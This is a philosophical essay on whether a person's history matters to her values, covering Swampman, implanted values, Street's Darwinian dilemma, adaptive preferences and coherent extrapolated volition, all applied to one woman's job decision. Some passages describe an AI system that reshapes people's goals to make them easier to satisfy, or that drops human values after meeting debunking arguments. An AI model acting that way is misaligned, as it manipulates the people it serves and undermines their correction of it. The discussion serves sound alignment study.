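A doctor who learns that a patient refused injections out of fear uses that history as evidence of what the patient values. Some philosophers give history a larger role, arguing that nobody can value a particular person without the right kind of past, or that a value can lose its authority once we know where it came from. If either claim is true, even a perfect description of Ana's present state of mind would leave out something important.

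### A duplicate without a past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, known as Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to go on writing philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise Davidson's friends, since it has never met them. He also couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

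Suppose the same thing happens to Ana the evening before she has to decide about the job. The duplicate would walk to Ana's flat, phone Ana's father and, apart from chance, give the employer the answer Ana would have given. Nobody could tell the two women apart by questionnaire or interview. But Ana's father did not raise the duplicate, and she has never met him. If Davidson is right, she has no thoughts about him and therefore can't value him.

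Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, distinguishes two kinds of history that such a duplicate lacks. Davidson was concerned with its lack of a personal history of dealing with the people and things it seems to think about. When Millikan described a similar duplicate in 1984, she was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary history.

Millikan's view is a teleological theory of content, which explains what a mental state is about partly by the function of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Functions come from history: hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. Even a heart too damaged to pump still has that function and is failing at it. Selection favoured brains that can form attachments and concepts, not Ana's love for this particular man, and her life with him gave those abilities their object. Nothing in the duplicate's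 past makes one use of her brain correct and another incorrect. Millikan says that if Swampman's brain makes good cannibal soup, that is as much its function as thinking, and concludes that he doesn't think at all.

### The objection from present structure

Many people find this conclusion absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics argue from this reaction that if Swampman has thoughts without having ancestors or a learning history, then having thoughts can't depend on either. The objection also has a scientific version. Psychologists want to explain behaviour, and whatever in Ana's head explains why she phones her father is in the duplicate's head too.

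Millikan replies that psychology is about humans, who resemble each other because they share ancestors and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Frogs resemble each other for the same reasons, which is why a student can learn about frogs by dissecting one. The duplicate resembles Ana for a different reason, so the generalisations of human psychology don't cover the duplicate. But Millikan accepts that someone who had studied Ana could still predict perfectly well what the duplicate would do, so this reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

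Her argument about reference is stronger. The duplicate would recognise, phone and help Ana's father, but this doesn't settle whether he is the man she loves. She wouldn't recognise him in a good disguise, and she would help a man from Australia who looked and sounded exactly like him if he turned up at the door. We would like to exclude such situations as abnormal, but Millikan argues that there is no principled way to decide which situations are normal without looking at how the person learned to recognise him. Ana's history settles the matter in her case, since she loves the man who raised her even when an impostor fools her.

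A defender of present structure could answer that Ana thinks of her father as "the man who raised me", and that this description refers to him without a theory of functions. But it refers to him because of her past, and the same description in her duplicate's thoughts would refer to nobody.

There is therefore good reason to think that Ana's history helps determine whom her value is about, though not how strongly that value affects what she does. This matters in practice because a system that secretly replaced her father with a convincing robot could keep her phoning, visiting and feeling content while taking away what she valued. The dispute makes no difference to ordinary predictions, because everyone whose values we might want to learn has a history.

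### Values implanted overnight

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about what makes a value a person's own. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, care about which of their desires move them to act. One addict may crave a drug but wish not to act on the craving, while another is content to act on it. The two differ in how their desires fit together now. Frankfurt thought that the origin of those desires was irrelevant, even if someone else had deliberately produced them.

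Suppose Ana puts her career first when she goes to bed, and someone rewires her brain overnight. She wakes up putting her father first, wants to be the kind of person who does, and feels no conflict about it. When she turns down the job, she meets Frankfurt's conditions for acting on a desire that is fully her own, but most people would say that whoever rewired her brain had taken the decision away from her.

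Alfred Mele used a similar case in 1995, in which brainwashers give an easygoing professor the values of her hard-working colleague. The two women now have the same values, arranged in the same way, but only the colleague developed hers over the years. Mele concluded that autonomy can't depend only on how a person's values are structured now. On his account, roughly, a person doesn't hold a value autonomously if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to control her mental life and she now can't get rid of it.

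Under John Christman's 1991 historical condition, a person's desire fails if she resisted its development, or would have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must be reasonably rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may impair her ability to reflect. Ana would presumably have resisted the rewiring, so her new priority fails this test.

Both historical accounts have trouble with childhood. At six, Ana didn't choose to hear her aunts praise devoted daughters, and she could hardly have judged what they told her. Mele can answer that the aunts didn't bypass abilities she already had. Christman can ask the adult Ana what she thinks of their influence, but she will answer using values her aunts helped to form. A thorough manipulator could also implant approval of the manipulation. Christman's extra conditions should rule this out, but it is hard to say which influences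 impair reflection without first deciding which are legitimate.

The Swampman case is also a problem for Mele, because his condition only excludes a certain kind of past, and someone with no past can satisfy it. If lightning created a physically identical copy of the rewired Ana, the copy could count as autonomous even though the original did not. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to side with Frankfurt.

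The historical accounts are safer for a system that can change people's values as well as learn them. Armstrong and Mindermann warned that such a system could make its task easier by giving people goals that are simple to satisfy. If it also made people wholeheartedly endorse those goals, Frankfurt's account would give no reason to object.

### A dilemma about evolution and value

So far the doubt has been whether a value is Ana's own. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, is concerned with whether things people value are really valuable. Her target is realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her argument has five steps:

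1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans judge to be valuable.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths or that it has some relation to them.
3. If it has none, most of our value judgements are probably wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it has some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
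5. Neither option is acceptable, so we should reject realism.

To support the first step, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers. Creatures with the opposite tendency would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help their offspring and those who have helped them. In her account, selection shaped tendencies simpler than finished moral judgements, such as experiencing a threat to one's young as demanding a response. These tendencies then influenced the judgements that people later formed using language and reflection. She admits that this evolutionary story is partly speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on it, but even a rough version would be enough for her argument.

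For the third step, Street compares a realist who denies any relation to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. She considers the objection that people can steer by reflecting on their values. She answers that reflection consists of testing some value judgements against others, so if selection distorted all the judgements people started with, it also distorted the ones they use for testing.

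The fourth step compares two explanations of why humans value what they do. Realists can say that our ancestors did better because they recognised evaluative truths. Street prefers to say that ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more surviving children. Her explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths. It is also clearer about how the judgements helped. Noticing a predator helps an animal avoid being eaten, but it is harder to see how noticing a truth about what ought to happen would help it survive. And her explanation covers judgements that many people now reject, such as the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment, which a realist can hardly say people came to accept because it is true.

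Street avoids the dilemma by denying that evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes. On one such view, what Ana has reason to do depends on what she would judge after adjusting all her evaluative judgements until they fit together. Evolution can then influence the truths about her reasons by influencing her attitudes, so it takes no luck for her attitudes to match those truths.

### Whether this commits the genetic fallacy

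The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses an example inspired by Richard Joyce to show how a debunking argument can avoid this fallacy. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native there. But you have lost your justification for the belief, because the pill would have produced it even if it were false.

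So anyone who claims only that our value judgements are unjustified does not commit the fallacy. But a belief's origin undercuts it only while nothing else supports the belief. If you looked baobabs up in a botany book, the pill would no longer matter. Street's reply about reflection is meant to show that we can't check value judgements in this way, because anything we consult is another value judgement. Her argument depends heavily on this point.

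Debunking also affects beliefs and wants differently. If a pill made you like chocolate, learning about the pill wouldn't show that you were mistaken to like it. An evolutionary explanation might undermine Ana's belief that a daughter ought to stay with a frail father, but it wouldn't show that she doesn't care about him. Losing the belief could change what she does if she is staying only because she thinks she ought to, but she has much less reason to reconsider if she is staying because she loves him. A system meant to act on her values has to find out why she is staying.

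### How realists reply

One reply is that selection could have favoured the ability to grasp evaluative truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends this view against what he considers the three main objections and concludes that realists can resist the dilemma.

David Enoch's reply assumes that survival is good, at least to some extent. Selection pushed our ancestors towards judgements that helped them survive, so many of those judgements would be true even though selection never responded to their truth. But Enoch's assumption is itself a value judgement, which is the kind of judgement in dispute. Realists can answer that people also have to rely on their eyes when they check whether eyesight is reliable.

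Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one side of the dilemma is tenable if pleasure is usually good, and the other is tenable if it is not. If pleasure is usually good, many of the things that selection has led people to enjoy and value are good for them because they enjoy them. If it is not, people are wrong about a great deal, and the sceptical conclusion is correct rather than far-fetched. He infers that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. That seems right, but it doesn't help realists find out whether pleasure is usually good.

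*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that the argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. It is much stranger to say that Ana's reasons for belief depend on her attitudes than to say that her reasons for action do. Since the dilemma rests on evidence about evolution, its defenders need that evidence to be a good reason for belief whatever anyone's attitudes are.

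None of these replies would give someone who doubted all their value judgements a neutral reason to trust them again. Perhaps nobody could give a neutral answer to such complete doubt in any area of knowledge. Debunking arguments are more useful when they are narrower, so that people can judge the suspect value by the values that remain. For example, many people decide that the preference for their own group is unfair, using a sense of fairness that also has an evolutionary history.

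### Debunking and AI alignment

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter for AI alignment even if they are unsound, because they can change how confident people should be in their values, and because an AI system might change its own values after encountering them. Aiming the system at human preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because people may want it to consider where their values came from, and may hold values they would give up if they knew more. Suppose someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would stop thinking so after learning how evolution produced that conviction. Even if moral truths depend entirely on people's attitudes, the origin then counts against the value by that person's own standards.

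They are more worried about a system that revises values too readily. A system that learned to discard prejudice against other species because of that prejudice's tribal origins might also discard the importance of friends and family, which could have similar origins. It might then discard Ana's concern for her father because of an argument she had never heard. A system that distrusts values with suspicious causes could also come to distrust its own, since it would know that its human trainers had shaped them. Hiding these arguments from a capable system probably wouldn't work, because it could find or reconstruct them.

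Dale and Saad conclude that responding too little to a debunking argument is better than responding too much, provided that people can correct the system later. A bad response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all members agree. As a test, they propose showing three differently trained copies of GPT-4 fabricated evidence that debunks the belief that premature death is bad, then having them vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The arrangement passes if at least one copy votes against the killing.

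The argument for caution is convincing, but the parliament is less so, because copies of one model could share a weakness despite their different outlooks. Dale and Saad also admit that the approach is less attractive where inaction is dangerous, as on a motorway. Ana's offer has a deadline, so a parliament that couldn't agree would in effect turn it down.

### Wants that have shrunk to fit

Evolution shaped everyone's values, but a person's circumstances can also shape what they want. In 1983 Jon Elster discussed this using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preference" for cases where a person stops wanting something because they can't have it, through a process they are not aware of. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that one doesn't like something.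 He was criticizing the idea that society should simply satisfy the wants people have, because a society can easily look just by satisfying wants that have shrunk to fit what is available.

Suppose Ana tells everyone she will take a job in another city, and then the employer withdraws the offer. Three months later she says that she never wanted to live there and that family has always come first for her. She may have discovered that she was happier near her father. Or she may be protecting herself from disappointment, and might change her mind if the employer called again. We can't tell which from her statement alone, but comparing what she said before and after the withdrawal, and then seeing how she responds to a renewed offer, could help.

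Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. In 2000 she described Jayamma, who had spent much of her life carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. Only the men could move up to better-paid work, and Jayamma saw no point in protesting. Nussbaum didn't object to every adjustment of this kind, since children who want to fly like birds eventually stop wanting to and are probably better off. She separated harmless adjustments from harmful ones using a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in political life.

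How a preference formed doesn't by itself show whether it is harmful. People can give up on flying and on fair pay in the same way, and telling the two apart takes a judgement about what people deserve. Having many options also shapes what people want. Someone who grew up rich may be unable to imagine being content with little, but hardly anyone calls their preference for wealth adaptive.

Observers could use the idea to overrule people they don't understand. Many disabled people say their lives go well, and a doctor who attributes this to adaptation can dismiss whatever they say. An official could do the same to any woman who chooses to stay at home with her children. Adding options is usually safer than ignoring the preference. If Jayamma's employer offered her the men's work at the kiln, she could take it without anyone overruling her, and if she still preferred carrying bricks, there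 would be much less reason to doubt her.

### Consulting a history that has not happened

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky extends this from what we would want if we knew more to what we would want if we also thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together". He includes the last condition because people develop by living and arguing with others, so predicting what each would decide alone would miss much of what improves them. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave other matters open.

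In Yudkowsky's hardest example, Fred says he has to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind and its history shows that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. This conclusion depends on Fred's other attitudes as well as the origin of his desire. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and would later be horrified by what he had wanted. If he had thought hatred an excellent reason to kill, the same history would have been no reason to set his desire aside. Elsewhere Yudkowsky says explicitly that having a physical cause doesn't reduce a moral statement's force.

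Knowing Ana's actual history therefore can't settle what she would want on this account, because that growth hasn't happened. In the urn model of repeated choices, if she started again with one white ball and one black ball, her share of white could end up anywhere. If she continued from 70 white balls and 30 black ones, it would end up between 60% and 80% more than 95% of the time. "Farther" suggests continuing from the person she is now, not giving her a new childhood. In the model, her past would then matter only through the mixture it had already produced. Real growth could be much less predictable, since new knowledge or new company might change the model's rules as well as the mixture of balls.

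Yudkowsky names three ways the prediction could go wrong. Ana's extrapolated wishes have spread if they could easily turn out in several ways, muddle if she would regret either choice, and distance if they would be hard to explain to her as she is now. He wants distant wishes to count more readily as warnings than as instructions. He also warns that people love to interfere in each other's lives, so a friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree with. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision.

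The proposal is also meant for humanity as a whole, so applying it to Ana's job stretches it. Yudkowsky suggests that people might live well under a small set of background rules that don't optimise every detail of individual lives, but he calls such ideas guesses and would not build them into the system at the start. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* criticises the definition as too loose to show whether the process would converge, or do so on only one answer. Both criticisms are fair. Without a way to run the process, two people who disagree about Ana can each claim that a wiser Ana would agree with them.

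### When Ana's answer and its explanation pull apart

Suppose the employer renews the offer. Ana tells her AI assistant to decline it, because family has always come first for her. But the assistant can see that in messages she sent before the employer withdrew the offer, she put the job first, and it suspects that she talked herself out of wanting it. The table applies each position to this case.

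| Position | What matters most | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she stands behind her priority now | Decline if she does |
| Christman | Whether she would have resisted the change had she noticed it | Show her the messages and ask |
| Mele | Whether the change bypassed her control and she can't undo it | Check whether she can seriously reconsider |
| Street | How the priority fits with the rest of what she values | Help her compare them |
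| Elster | Whether she wants less only because she could have less | Make sure she knows the offer is real, then ask again |
| Nussbaum | Whether she has a real opportunity to do either | Keep the offer open and look for care for her father |
| Yudkowsky, for a friend's help | Whether she would readily agree with the correction | Explain, then accept her answer |
| Dale and Saad | Whether a mistake could be put right | Change its view of her values only slightly |

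The table omits Davidson and Millikan because their theories concern whom her value is about, and nobody doubts that it is about her father.

Almost all of these positions are compatible with showing Ana the messages before replying to the employer. They differ more if she reads them and still wants to decline. Frankfurt would accept her answer, and so would Yudkowsky if the assistant were a human friend. Christman would too, as long as she was thinking clearly. Elster could still suspect that the old disappointment was shaping her answer, but he would have much weaker grounds now that the job is available.

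If someone had rewired her overnight, she might read the same messages and give the same answer just as calmly. Frankfurt would still accept her answer, but Mele would not, and he would need to know what had happened that night to tell the two cases apart.
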